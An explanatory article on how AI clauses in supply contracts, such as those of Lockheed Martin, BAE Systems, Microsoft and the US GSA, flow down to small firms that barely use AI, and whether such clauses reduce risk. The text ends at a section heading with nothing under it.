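# AI Clauses in Supply Contracts: What Reaches Firms That Barely Use AI, and Whether It Reduces Risk

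## How a duty passes from contract to contract

AI clauses are contract terms that set duties on a supplier's use of artificial intelligence, such as disclosing it or keeping the buyer's data out of it. Governments and large companies now include these terms in their supply contracts. Some are flow-down clauses, which require the supplier to put the same duty into its contracts with its own suppliers. Because those suppliers have suppliers too, the duty can reach a firm several contracts away from the original buyer, and that firm's only AI may be the writing assistant in its office software. It is uncertain whether the clause still reduces risk that far down the chain. Most of the evidence comes from older cybersecurity and working-conditions duties that buyers passed on in the same way.

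Flow-down is an old device, and people who write rules for AI tend to take it for granted. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced AI laboratories against attack by states, lists "requirements flow-down to sub-tier contractors" among its measures for governing suppliers. What such a measure can achieve depends on how the contracts in a supply chain connect and where those connections are missing.

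### Buyers, tiers and privity

Suppose a government department orders a fleet of vehicles. It signs a contract with one firm, the prime contractor, which buys parts and services from subcontractors, which buy from others again. A firm's tier is its distance from the final buyer, counted in contracts: the prime contractor is the first tier, its subcontractor the second, and so on down. (American procurement rules often start one step lower and call the prime contractor's own subcontractor a "first-tier subcontractor".)

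A hypothetical third-tier firm, a metal-plating shop with 30 employees, coats brackets for a machining company, which sells them to the prime contractor. Most of the shop's 12 customers have never heard of the department's order.

The department has no contract with the shop. Under a rule that lawyers call privity, normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so if the shop breaks a promise to the machining company, the machining company can sue but the department cannot. The same rule stops the shop from claiming an unpaid bill from the department. Many legal systems make exceptions, most commonly for a contract that two parties expressly write for the benefit of a third. Even then, a buyer higher in the chain cannot impose such a term, because somebody lower down has to agree to it.

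Flow-down clauses are the usual way round this. The department requires the prime contractor to do something and to require the same of its subcontractors, who must require it of theirs. Each firm owes this duty only to its own customer. If the plating shop breaks its duty, only the machining company can claim against it. The department can claim only against the prime contractor, and the prime contractor only against the machining company. If the machining company forgets to copy the clause into its contract with the shop, it has broken its own contract, but the shop has no duty under the clause.

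### How standard terms bind a small seller

These promises come in an exhibit, a standard document of terms that the buyer attaches to the order or incorporates by reference. A small supplier rarely negotiates them one by one. For example, the American defence company Lockheed Martin applies the 43 clauses of its *CorpDoc 2SER General Provisions for Subcontracts/Purchase Orders for Commercial Services* (2026) to firms that sell it commercial services under a US government prime contract.

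The document can bind a seller that has not signed it. Acknowledging the order, accepting payment or starting work counts as "unqualified acceptance", and the contract includes every document and exhibit to which it refers. Any conditions the seller adds in its reply have no effect unless Lockheed Martin accepts them in writing. Failure to enforce a term does not waive it, so a firm may work for years under a duty that nobody has mentioned to it and still be in breach.

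The document extends duties below the seller in more than one way, most directly by requiring the seller to copy terms into its subcontracts. Under the clause on counterfeit work, the seller must buy from original manufacturers or their authorised distributors, get written approval before using another source, and report at once if it learns that it has delivered a fake. The last paragraph, (h), requires the seller to include paragraphs (a) to (f) and (h) itself, "or equivalent provisions", in lower-tier subcontracts for items that will form part of the work. Because (h) is included, every firm that accepts the clause must also pass it on.

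The list omits paragraph (g), which contains the remedy. It requires the seller to replace counterfeit items at its own expense and pay for removing them, installing genuine ones and testing the result. A third-tier firm is therefore bound by the rules of conduct but not automatically liable for these costs. This is defensible, because a seller that keeps the liability has good reason to write its own remedy into the subcontract. But the clause does not require it to, and a small second-tier firm without a lawyer may copy only the paragraphs it has to.

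A seller can be liable for its subcontractors' conduct even if it passes no clauses on to them. If a violation of law by the seller's "suppliers, or subcontractors at any tier" costs Lockheed Martin a fine or a cut in its own contract price, the company may recover the sum from the seller, including by paying less under another contract between them. A general indemnity also covers losses from any act or omission by the same firms in performing the seller's obligations. In the vehicle example, terms like these would make the machining company liable for the plating shop's conduct. A cautious machining company would therefore have a reason to pass on more clauses than it was told to, since each extra promise from the shop may help it recover its losses.

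Some rights also pass up the chain. The seller's warranties extend to Lockheed Martin's customers, who may also inspect the work. But the seller may not contact those customers about the contract without permission, except in cases such as reporting fraud or making a legally required report. A supplier that doesn't understand a duty that began with the government usually has to ask the company in between what it means.

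These terms also show how a duty reaches firms that it hardly concerns. They are for sellers of services, yet every seller must warrant that its work, and any substances in it, comply with European and other chemical laws. The seller must also supply, on request, the registry numbers of the chemicals in every component, "for itself and all sub-tier suppliers". A translation firm makes the same warranty as an industrial cleaning firm. By contrast, the customs clause applies only if the contract involves importing, and the open-source software clause only if the seller delivers software. Such a condition is a scope trigger, the fact that makes a clause apply to a firm. The chemical warranties have a much weaker trigger, because words such as "as applicable" leave the seller to decide whether the warranties apply to it.

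One reason to draft this way is that a single document for every service contract is easy to maintain. It also catches the unexpected seller whose service does bring a solvent onto the site. A translator can truthfully give the warranty, and doing so takes little more than the time to read it and conclude that it is irrelevant. A broad clause becomes a problem when it requires work, such as a register, a policy or an annual declaration, from everyone it covers. Lockheed Martin now has a paragraph on AI in its information-security terms, and many firms use very little AI.

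### How many firms barely use AI

A low-use firm neither builds nor sells AI and uses it only occasionally or as embedded AI, which is a feature of a product the firm bought for another purpose, such as a word processor. No official statistic counts low-use firms. The closest is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks employers whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. In the latest results tabulated in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, 25.0% of US employer businesses had done so, for the two weeks ending November 1, 2026.

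That figure depends heavily on the question. Until the autumn of 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording left out simple tasks like drafting emails. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms reporting uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had missed, and rules out a sudden surge in actual use. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and to give new examples.

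| What the Census Bureau asked about | When | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in "producing goods or services" | September 2023 to October 2025 | about 10% at the end |
| AI in "any of its business functions" | from November 2025 | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% by early October 2026 |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any business function | from October 19, 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

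The new name hardly changed the share of firms answering yes. The share answering that they did not know rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), although nobody has established that the renaming caused the rise. A sizeable minority of employers therefore cannot say whether they use AI, yet an AI clause may require them to declare it.

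Other surveys give much higher rates. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms were using AI. Part of the gap comes from weighting. Weighting firms by staff numbers, rather than counting each firm once, raises the rate because large companies use more AI and would otherwise be outnumbered by thousands of very small businesses. But even in this survey, use was light. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week.

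How deeply firms use AI matters more here than whether they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, draws on extra questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. At that time, 18% of firms used AI in some business function, and 57% of those used it in three functions or fewer, so about 8% of all firms used it in four or more. The number of functions is only a rough guide, since a firm could use AI intensively in just one, and use has grown since the survey. On a poster of the paper's results, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) also note that the response rate was only about 10%, although that still meant some 117,000 businesses. These limits don't change the broad conclusion that most American employers are low-use firms.

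The plating shop is typical of them. The software developer Simon Willison averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October 2026 and found that 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 employees used AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Manufacturers use AI less than firms in sectors such as finance, and production is among the functions where firms are least likely to use it. The shop's only AI is an assistant in the word processor and the email program, which the office manager sometimes uses to tidy up a quotation.

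### Small use, large exposure

A second invented firm, a translation bureau with eight employees, also counts as low-use. In Willison's averages, 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees report using AI, slightly less than in the plating shop's size class. The bureau translates technical manuals, many of them confidential, and has never decided to adopt AI, but occasionally a translator with a deadline pastes a chapter into an online AI tool. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms use it in a business function, and notes that workers sometimes use it without any formal adoption by the firm. If nobody had pasted anything in the last two weeks, the bureau could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it did not use AI.

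The two firms differ in exposure, the harm that a supplier's use of AI could cause the buyer. A clumsy sentence in a plating quotation does little harm, but the bureau loses control of a confidential manual the first time it sends it to an outside service. The amount of AI a firm uses is therefore a poor guide to how much a buyer should worry about it, and a clause that sorts suppliers by amount of use would put these two in the same group.

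Suppose both firms receive a clause forbidding them to enter a customer's confidential material into AI tools without permission. The bureau's owner might block the online tool, or pay for one that does not keep the text and get the customer's consent. Either step would be risk control, a change in what a firm does that lowers the chance or size of a harm, in this case a leak. Or the owner might sign an attestation, a statement that the firm meets the requirement, and file it without telling the translators, who keep pasting text into the tool. This is paperwork compliance, in which the firm produces the required documents but does not change its practice. The duty may also weaken or disappear before it reaches the person doing the work. If the bureau sends extra work to a freelancer under a one-page agreement that mentions only "applicable laws", the agreement does not pass on the ban. Dilution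 is the loss of a duty's content, its coverage or the person responsible for it as it passes along a chain.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of gap between rules and results. In the first, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it, as when the bureau's owner files the attestation and changes nothing. In the second, which they call means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule, sometimes with great effort, but its actions have little to do with the rule's purpose. They argue that this second gap has become more common as outsiders demand more evidence of compliance.

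The plating shop is a likely place for compliance that is real but does little to reduce risk. Its 12 customers may each send a differently worded AI clause, and a conscientious owner might respond by writing an AI policy, keeping a register of every program with an AI feature and giving all 30 employees an hour's training each year. It would be unfair to call this paperwork compliance, because the shop would actually do the work. But the work would do next to nothing for the buyer if no one had ever put a confidential drawing into an AI tool. An auditor could confirm that the shop follows its policy in full without learning whether the policy had reduced any risk.

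## What AI clauses now ask of suppliers

Most AI clauses combine some of the same eight duties. The supplier may have to disclose that it uses AI, get approval before using it, keep the buyer's data out of AI tools, warrant that it has the rights to what it uses and delivers, trace AI-made content, report incidents, hold a certificate or outside assessment, and pass the terms on to its own suppliers. The clauses differ more in when these duties apply. Some duties apply only to a firm that delivers an AI product, while others apply to anyone who uses a chatbot during the job.

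Three large companies' terms contain examples of seven of these duties. Lockheed Martin has an AI paragraph in its terms for commercial services, and BAE Systems, another defence company, has one in *BAEDOC USGOV Commercial Goods and/or Services* (2025). Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) explains the company's compliance programme for suppliers, and its Supplier Data Protection Requirements (2026) contain the detailed rules. Microsoft issued both documents in March. The example of plain disclosure comes from the State of California.

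| Duty | An actual clause | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | California: give written notice of generative AI in the bid | Bidders that will deliver it, or whose use materially affects the contract |
| Get approval first | BAE Systems: no AI tools in the work without written authorization | Every supplier that wants to use AI in the work |
| Keep data out of AI tools | Lockheed Martin: no company information in AI tools unless the contract requires it | Every seller that holds such information |
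| Warrant rights | Lockheed Martin: the seller owns or has licensed the AI | Sellers that use or deliver AI |
| Trace AI-made content | Lockheed Martin: explain on request where the content came from | Sellers whose work includes such content |
| Report incidents | Microsoft: report faults that harm an AI system's intended use | Suppliers of services involving AI systems |
| Hold a certificate | Microsoft: independent assessment or ISO 42001 | Suppliers that provide AI systems or run them for Microsoft |
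| Pass the terms on | Microsoft: subcontractors must accept terms at least as protective | Suppliers whose subcontractors handle Microsoft's data |

### Two defence companies' terms

Lockheed Martin's AI paragraph, more than halfway through its exhibit, defines AI as technology that enables machines to "simulate human intelligence and problem-solving capabilities", including machine learning and chatbots. A seller may not train an AI tool on the company's information, or enter the information into one, unless the contract requires it. Only the company's procurement representative can change the contract, so an engineer's informal approval is not enough. Export-controlled information must stay out of AI tools even when the contract calls for AI.

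Lockheed Martin's clause lets the seller use AI on material that did not come from Lockheed Martin. BAE Systems is stricter and prohibits suppliers from using AI tools "directly or indirectly" in the work without prior written authorization. Typing BAE's information into a prompt counts as use. An authorized supplier is "wholly responsible" for the accuracy and completeness of the output and must identify which parts AI generated.

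Neither company exempts embedded AI. A spam filter that relies on machine learning fits Lockheed Martin's definition, so a seller that receives a specification by email has arguably put it into an AI tool before anybody opens the message. Lockheed Martin is unlikely to enforce the clause that way, but a supplier cannot tell from the text which uses the company would object to.

On rights, Lockheed Martin's AI paragraph requires the seller to warrant that it owns or has properly licensed the tool. A separate, older warranty covers the output and says that the work infringes nobody's intellectual property. If a chatbot reproduces a protected passage and the seller delivers it, the seller pays for the claim, even though it had no practical way to check what the tool had copied. BAE Systems has a similar warranty and also takes ownership of most intellectual property that arises from the work.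 Its AI paragraph adds that using AI does not change these rights. A supplier may be unable to ensure this, because American law gives no copyright to text that a machine wrote without a human author.

Two of the duties Lockheed Martin places on sellers apply only when the company asks. The seller must then show where AI-generated content came from, including its "source content", and demonstrate that its use of AI follows the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI. Someone who used a chatbot can seldom name the texts behind a particular sentence. A small firm could offer little more than a log of the tool, the prompt and the person who checked the answer, and it would have to start the log before anyone asked. Lockheed Martin requires sellers to keep contract records for three years after final payment.

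The duty to report incidents covers some mistakes in using AI, although it is not specific to AI. A seller that learns of a compromise of information must notify the company within 72 hours and pay for the investigation. "Compromise" includes inadvertent disclosure, so it could easily cover an employee pasting a restricted document into a public chatbot.

Neither company's AI paragraph requires suppliers to include it in their subcontracts, although other clauses in the same exhibits do have such a requirement. Lockheed Martin's export-control clause must go into certain subcontracts, for example, and BAE Systems requires suppliers to copy its quality clause into theirs, "including this sentence". Lockheed Martin's AI paragraph is therefore not a flow-down clause in the strict sense. It reaches subcontractors only if a seller worried about its liability for them chooses to include it.

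### The two clauses in two small firms

Suppose the plating shop and the translation bureau each sell directly to both defence companies, and the shop's office manager uses the word processor's assistant to tidy up a quotation for Lockheed Martin. If the draft contains only the shop's prices and delivery dates, the manager has entered none of Lockheed Martin's information. If it repeats the dimensions and coating specification from the company's request, using the assistant breaks the clause, even just to correct the grammar. The shop can easily avoid this by keeping the assistant away from documents that quote a customer's specification.

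BAE Systems' clause would affect the same office differently. A quotation comes before the contract, so it is probably not part of the work, though BAE's information still should not go into the prompt. A test report delivered with the finished brackets is part of the work, so the shop would need written authorization before using the assistant on it. The practical answer is again to switch the assistant off for BAE's documents, because waiting for permission to polish two paragraphs would take longer than writing them by hand.

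The same clauses affect the bureau's main service and fit its exposure well. A translator who pastes a chapter of Lockheed Martin's manual into an online tool breaches the ban, even if the translation is excellent and the tool deletes the text afterwards. The bureau could lawfully use machine translation only if the contract required it. It might also have to report the paste within 72 hours of the owner learning of it.

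BAE Systems could authorize the tool, but the bureau would then have to identify the AI-generated portions. That would be difficult because many translators correct machine output sentence by sentence, keeping one phrase and rewriting the next. The bureau could mark every page as partly AI-generated, which would be true but useless to the reader, or record each edit, which could take longer than the translation. BAE Systems would learn more about the likely errors from a statement that a named translator had checked the whole text.

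### Microsoft's programme, step by step

Microsoft's requirements are much longer than a contract paragraph, and its purchasing software enforces them. The requirements apply to suppliers worldwide that process Microsoft's personal data or confidential data "and/or use AI Systems" in their work for the company (Microsoft, *SSPA* page). The October 2024 edition applied only to suppliers that handled the two kinds of data (Microsoft, 2024), and Microsoft added users of AI systems the following April (Microsoft, 2025).

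The definition of an AI system is broad enough to include everyday tools. It covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and Microsoft gives translating text as an example of a prediction. A bureau that uses machine translation on a Microsoft job therefore uses an AI system.

Next, the supplier chooses a data processing profile by stating what data it handles, where it handles it, and whether it uses subcontractors, hosts websites or supplies online software. With each answer, the supplier gains approval for that kind of work and takes on its requirements, so it can avoid some duties by giving up the work that triggers them. Microsoft sorts the combinations into nine numbered profiles. The less demanding profiles require only an annual attestation, while the others also require independent assurance.

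The profile has two options for AI. A "Publisher" develops, owns, manages or controls AI systems that it will provide to Microsoft. A "Deployer" provides services that involve deploying, integrating or operating AI systems, such as hosting a chatbot for Microsoft's customers. Choosing either option adds Section K, the AI section of the requirements.

Section K has 13 requirements, and they suit a firm that is responsible for an AI system. Microsoft requires the supplier to:

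- accept Microsoft's AI contract terms, and avoid uses that count as prohibited practices;
- name a person or team responsible for the system and carry out risk assessments;
- keep an incident plan that includes how long it takes to roll the system back or shut a feature off;
- disclose error rates, known limits, and defences against attacks such as data poisoning;
- monitor the system, and tell customers if it proves unfit for an intended use.

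A software company that sells Microsoft a support chatbot can do all this, but the plating shop could not state the false-positive rate of the assistant in its word processor, because only the assistant's maker has the data.

Publishers and Deployers must also have someone outside the firm confirm that they comply with Section K. They can hire an independent assessor or submit an ISO 42001 certificate, which covers the international standard for managing AI. *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026), a guide by Schellman, a firm that performs these assessments, explains that version 12 extended this requirement to both groups. The supplier pays the assessor. Microsoft accepts only a letter without qualifications, so the supplier must fix every failing before submitting one.

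Finally, a supplier has 90 days from the request to complete its annual attestation, and the programme's staff are not allowed to extend this deadline. If the supplier misses it, its status changes from green to red, and Microsoft cannot process new purchase orders for work within the programme's scope. The 90-day limit also applies to the tasks that follow a change of profile. For those tasks, Microsoft warns that a late supplier risks having its account deactivated in the accounts payable system.

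This is a stronger sanction than most contract terms carry, because Microsoft does not have to sue or prove a loss. But a missing answer triggers it most reliably. Staff review any requirement that a supplier marks "does not apply", and the supplier must explain why in a detailed comment. Staff may ask for evidence behind other answers, but they do not automatically give a claim of compliance the same review. A small firm in a hurry therefore has some incentive to claim compliance with a rule that does not apply to it.

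### The supplier that only uses AI tools

A firm that uses AI tools in its work for Microsoft, but does not supply or run them for Microsoft, is in the programme but probably outside Section K. It fits neither AI option in the profile. The program guide describes Deployers as suppliers that put AI systems into Microsoft's products or operations, or make them available through cloud platforms, and a translator who only uses AI tools to translate does neither.

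However, the requirements leave it unclear whether Section K covers a supplier that only uses AI to do its work. Microsoft limits the section to suppliers whose services to the company involve AI systems, and a translation done with AI could be said to involve one. Section K's ban on prohibited practices also covers merely using a system. Such a supplier can ask the programme's staff to review its case, and it would be sensible to keep their reply.

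A supplier outside Section K can still have AI duties. Under a general training requirement, anyone who has to process data in an AI system for Microsoft's services must complete AI training suited to their role. For the bureau, this would mean a short course for the translators who use the tool, with attendance records. The course could prevent a leak if it covers what not to paste and where.

The bureau's use of freelancers matters more under these rules than its use of AI. Documentation for Microsoft's products counts as confidential data. If the bureau's own staff translate an ordinary manual without personal data on its own computers, Microsoft asks only for an attestation. If the bureau sends a chapter to a freelancer, it is using a subcontractor, which Microsoft considers "a high-risk factor", and the bureau must get an independent assessment or a certificate under ISO 27001, the information-security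 standard. The freelancer must also agree in writing to terms that protect the data at least as well as the bureau's own terms do.

The guide does not make clear whether an outside AI tool also counts as a subcontractor. Under the guide, most suppliers of online software must declare a subcontractor if a third party's cloud hosts Microsoft's data. By the same logic, a translation service that receives the manual might count, and the bureau would then need the independent check because it sent the text to that service. The plating shop could face a similar check without using AI at all, because Microsoft treats information about manufacturing components of its products as highly confidential, and a firm that holds such drawings on its own premises needs independent assurance.

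### Public buyers

Several governments have also written AI terms. The US General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, has its own clause. Other public buyers tend to start by asking suppliers for disclosure, or to write separate terms for different kinds of supplier.

Under California's standard notice, bidders must state in writing whether they will deliver generative AI to the state. They must also report using it to produce all or part of a deliverable, but only if that use materially affects how a state system works, the risk to the state, or performance of the contract. Under this materiality test, the plating shop would not have to report using AI to tidy its quotation. The translation bureau might have to report machine-translating a safety manual, since that could affect all three.

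In Britain, the Cabinet Office's procurement policy note 017 (February 2025) gives departments sample questions for bidders. Some ask whether the bidder used AI to write its tender. Buyers should treat the answers to these as information and not score them. Others ask about AI in delivering the service. A firm that barely uses AI can answer both kinds in a few lines, and the buyer can follow up if an answer raises concerns. But the answers describe the firm's plans when it bid, and a software update may add an AI feature a month into the contract.

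Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes one set of model clauses for sellers that use AI to perform a service and another for sellers that develop an AI system for the government. A consultant who drafts with a chatbot therefore avoids terms about training data and model testing, provided the agency buying the service chooses the right set.

The European Union's model clauses are narrower because they are meant for public authorities buying an AI system. A group of public buyers working with the European Commission published the updated version in March 2025. A full set covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing, and a light set covers others. Authorities attach either set to a contract as a schedule, and the main agreement covers matters such as payment and liability. An authority buying printed leaflets or plated brackets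 has no reason to use either set.

The AI Act itself requires one kind of contract, a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for that system (Article 25(4)). The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The requirement exempts most tools and components that third parties release to the public under a free and open-source licence. The Act's recitals give model training, testing and integration into software as examples of what such third parties supply, so the requirement is not aimed at a firm that merely uses an AI writing assistant.

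### What a contract cannot change

The parties to a contract can agree who keeps the records, who tests the system and who pays when something goes wrong, but they cannot change a firm's status under the law. Under the AI Act, a firm is a deployer if it uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. A translation bureau in the EU that uses an AI tool on a customer's manual is therefore a deployer, even if its contract calls it a "user" or makes the customer responsible for all AI compliance.

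Firms could easily confuse Microsoft's labels with the legal categories. The bureau is a deployer under the Act but most likely not a "Deployer" in Microsoft's profile, where the word describes suppliers that run AI for Microsoft. An owner who confuses the two definitions could take on 13 unnecessary requirements or overlook a legal duty. Microsoft provides that the law prevails where it conflicts with the requirements, but the supplier still has to work out which legal category it belongs to.

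### Why every supplier gets the same exhibit

Many buyers send AI terms to all their suppliers, not just those whose use of AI might hurt them, partly because sorting suppliers costs far more than keeping one exhibit for all of them. A buyer with 10,000 suppliers would need someone to find out what each one does with AI, and to ask again whenever a supplier changed its software.

Buyers also prefer broad clauses because they fear leaving gaps. If a supplier without an AI clause leaks a drawing through a chatbot, somebody in the buyer's legal department has to explain why the clause was missing. A broad clause also saves the buyer the work of sorting suppliers. Thousands of suppliers each lose a little time as a result, such as the hour a plating shop spends reading an irrelevant paragraph, but nobody has to explain that time and it never appears in the buyer's accounts.

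The new paragraph's place in the contract also affects which suppliers it covers. BAE Systems added AI to its clause on open-source software. Lockheed Martin added it to its clause on information security, so its ban applies to every seller that accepts the exhibit and receives information from the company. If the company had put the ban in its own open-source clause, it would have covered only sellers that deliver software.

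Once such language is in a standard form, it can stay there long after the reasons for it have gone. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (Gulati and Scott, 2013) examines a clause in government bonds that promises creditors equal ranking. In 2000 a Brussels court read the clause in a way that let a creditor who had refused a debt settlement block payments to those who had accepted. Most specialists thought the reading was wrong, and it threatened future debt restructurings. Yet law firms kept putting the clause into new bonds for years, and many of the lawyers Gulati and Scott interviewed could not explain its purpose. If lawyers left a known risk in contracts worth billions, a purchasing department is unlikely to hurry to remove an AI clause that only wastes a few hours of a supplier's time.

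The comparison is limited because a bond's terms are hard to change after its sale, while a buyer can revise its exhibit for the next order. BAE Systems even incorporates interim terms that it posts on its website after the contract begins. Microsoft has also shortened its AI terms. According to Schellman, version 12 cut the total number of requirements from 67 to 63, mostly by merging or removing items in Section K. One deleted item had required a responsible AI programme, but version 12 still lists documents about such a programme as evidence for other requirements. Schellman thinks Microsoft was removing duplication and that suppliers' obligations probably did not fall.

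## Which suppliers a clause reaches: three versions of one federal clause

The most direct way for a buyer to spare firms AI duties that hardly concern them is to change the condition that makes the clause apply. The US General Services Administration (GSA) did this twice in 2026 with its clause 552.239-7001. The March draft covered AI that a contractor used for the work. In June, GSA limited the clause to government data processed by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The final version, in force since October 19, applies when the government is buying AI. Both changes released firms that posed little risk, but the last one also released firms like the translation bureau, which sells no AI but can leak a confidential manual.

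The clause's trigger matters a great deal because GSA buys so many ordinary things. Federal agencies use its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts, to order commercial goods and services, including furniture and translation. A clause in every Schedule contract reaches thousands of firms that sell no AI.

### March: AI used in the work

Some duties in the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), apply to AI that a contractor merely uses. This is broader than the draft's instruction to contracting officers, the officials who sign federal contracts, to insert the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which seems to exclude firms selling vehicles or translations. The contractor would have had to disclose "all AI systems used in performance of this contract" within 30 days of the award, and all of them would have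 had to be American. A translation bureau that relied on the German service DeepL would have needed another tool.

Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), a law firm's alert, therefore read the draft as covering both AI that a contractor provides and AI that it uses in the work. GSA also planned to add the clause to all new and existing Schedule contracts, according to *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), from the law firm Venable. The narrow opening would then have protected almost nobody who sold through the Schedule.

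The draft's broadest provision was its definition of a "Service Provider", which covered anyone who "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" without being a party to the contract. GSA could not enforce the clause against a company it had no contract with, so it made the contractor responsible for that company's compliance. The translation bureau would have had to answer for whether the maker of its online tool kept the government's data separate from other customers' data, logged every time a person viewed it, and deleted it when the contract ended. Even if the maker were willing to promise all this, the bureau could hardly check it from a subscription page. The bureau would also have had to give 30 days' notice before adding a new provider, and many translation jobs take less time than that.

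The draft did not instruct contractors to copy the clause into their subcontracts, although this liability gave them a reason to.

The draft took its definition of an AI system from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor. The plating shop's writing assistant was therefore probably exempt. But the draft cited only the section number of the law, so the shop's owner would have had to look up the statute to find the exemption. A cautious owner who did not look it up would have declared the assistant.

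### June: language models and government data

GSA had planned to include the clause in Refresh 31, one of its periodic updates to the terms of all Schedule contracts. In late March, GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that the agency would consider it for Refresh 32 instead. GSA published a rewrite on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) lists what contractors had disliked in March, including the broad scope, the ban on foreign components and the government's unlimited licence to use a contractor's AI.

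Under the new trigger, contracting officers were to insert the clause "when Government data will be processed by a LLM", as quoted in comments by the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government. This follows exposure more closely than the March wording did. A contractor that used a chatbot only for its own advertising would have had no duties under the clause, but a translation bureau could have been covered if one of its translators pasted an agency's manual into a chatbot.

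Limiting the clause to LLMs created a new gap. The March draft had defined an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses to user prompts". An older translation engine that translates text without a prompt is arguably not an LLM under that definition, even though it sends the same manual to the same kind of outside server.

The June draft also exempted two kinds of use. One was AI embedded in common commercial products, as the law firm PilieroMazza (2026) explained. The March draft had included this exemption only through a cross-reference, while the June draft stated it directly. The other was incidental use, which the law firm Alston & Bird understood as secondary and nonessential. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) found the boundaries of both exemptions unclear. If a translator at the bureau runs a chapter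 through a chatbot twice a year, that sounds incidental because it is rare, but translation is the whole service the agency is paying for. And an AI assistant embedded in a word processor can take in an entire confidential report as easily as a separate chatbot can.

GSA used a different trigger for flow-down, based on a firm's role in supplying the model. It named four roles: the LLM's developer, service provider, system integrator and system operator. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a companion clause for each. According to Letson and colleagues, the requirements would have flowed down the entire LLM supply chain, including to firms that might have no part in the prime contract.

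It is hard to contract with every supplier whose role the clause lists. The developer of an open-weight model puts the trained model online for anyone to download, and may never learn that a federal contractor has done so. The only agreement between them may be a public licence that the contractor cannot change. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, called this part of the flow-down unworkable and asked GSA to clarify the scope and introduce the clause in phases (PSC (2026)).

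The June draft covered fewer firms than the March draft, but PilieroMazza judged the duties on the firms still covered to be far more detailed and enforceable.

### October: AI that the government buys

GSA announced the final version on September 28, after more than 75 comments over the summer. According to a law firm's summary, Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause now applies when two conditions are met. The government must be buying an LLM or a product, such as a chatbot, an AI agent or a document tool, in which LLM functionality is a "material feature". Government data must also go into the model or come out of it.

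The final clause is "self-deleting", meaning it can appear in a contract but have no effect. It does not apply when the contractor uses LLMs only in its internal systems, or when a product's LLM functions play no part in what the government needs or how it uses the product. However, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the contracting officer can identify an internal tool as covered even if the government neither receives it nor has access to it.

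GSA reversed its treatment of office software. The June version exempted an assistant inside a common word processor because of the kind of product it came in. The final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, provided the government is getting them. If an agency buys a word processor with an assistant for its staff to use on official papers, the seller may have duties under the clause, but the plating shop can use the same program in its own office without taking on any such duties.

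Self-deletion means GSA does not have to sort its contracts perfectly, but it moves part of the sorting to the supplier. A firm has to read a long clause on LLMs to work out that it does not apply. If the firm wrongly decides that the clause does not apply, it may work for years without the protections the agency thinks are in place.

### Two conditions for passing the clause on

Published accounts of the final flow-down rule seem to differ. Will reports that the clause now flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data, whereas the June draft relied on roles. Wiley describes a task-based test, under which the clause must go to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data as part of the purchase.

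The definition of "Subcontractor" reconciles them. Under the clause, a firm is a subcontractor only if it supplies something in connection with the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". This definition contains the data condition and the flow-down rule contains the task condition, so a firm appears to have to meet both before a contractor must pass the clause to it.

Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to answer questions from the public. The company that runs the model and stores the conversations meets both conditions. The developer of the open-weight model that the chatbot uses has done an AI task but never handles the agency's data, so the clause does not have to reach it. The clause also does not have to reach a bureau that translates the agency's leaflets for the project, because the bureau handles data but does no AI task.

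The result changes if the vendor hires the bureau to read the chatbot's Spanish conversations and flag wrong answers. The bureau then handles government data and is arguably monitoring an LLM, so the vendor would have to pass the clause on to it, even if none of the bureau's staff use AI. A firm therefore cannot conclude that an AI clause does not concern it just because it uses little AI itself.

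Contractors also need not pass on the clause's rules on foreign control for open-source components, or for a model whose developer has released everything behind it, including the training data. An open-weight model does not qualify. This exception matters less because a developer that never handles the agency's data seems to fall outside the flow-down anyway.

### What a covered firm must do

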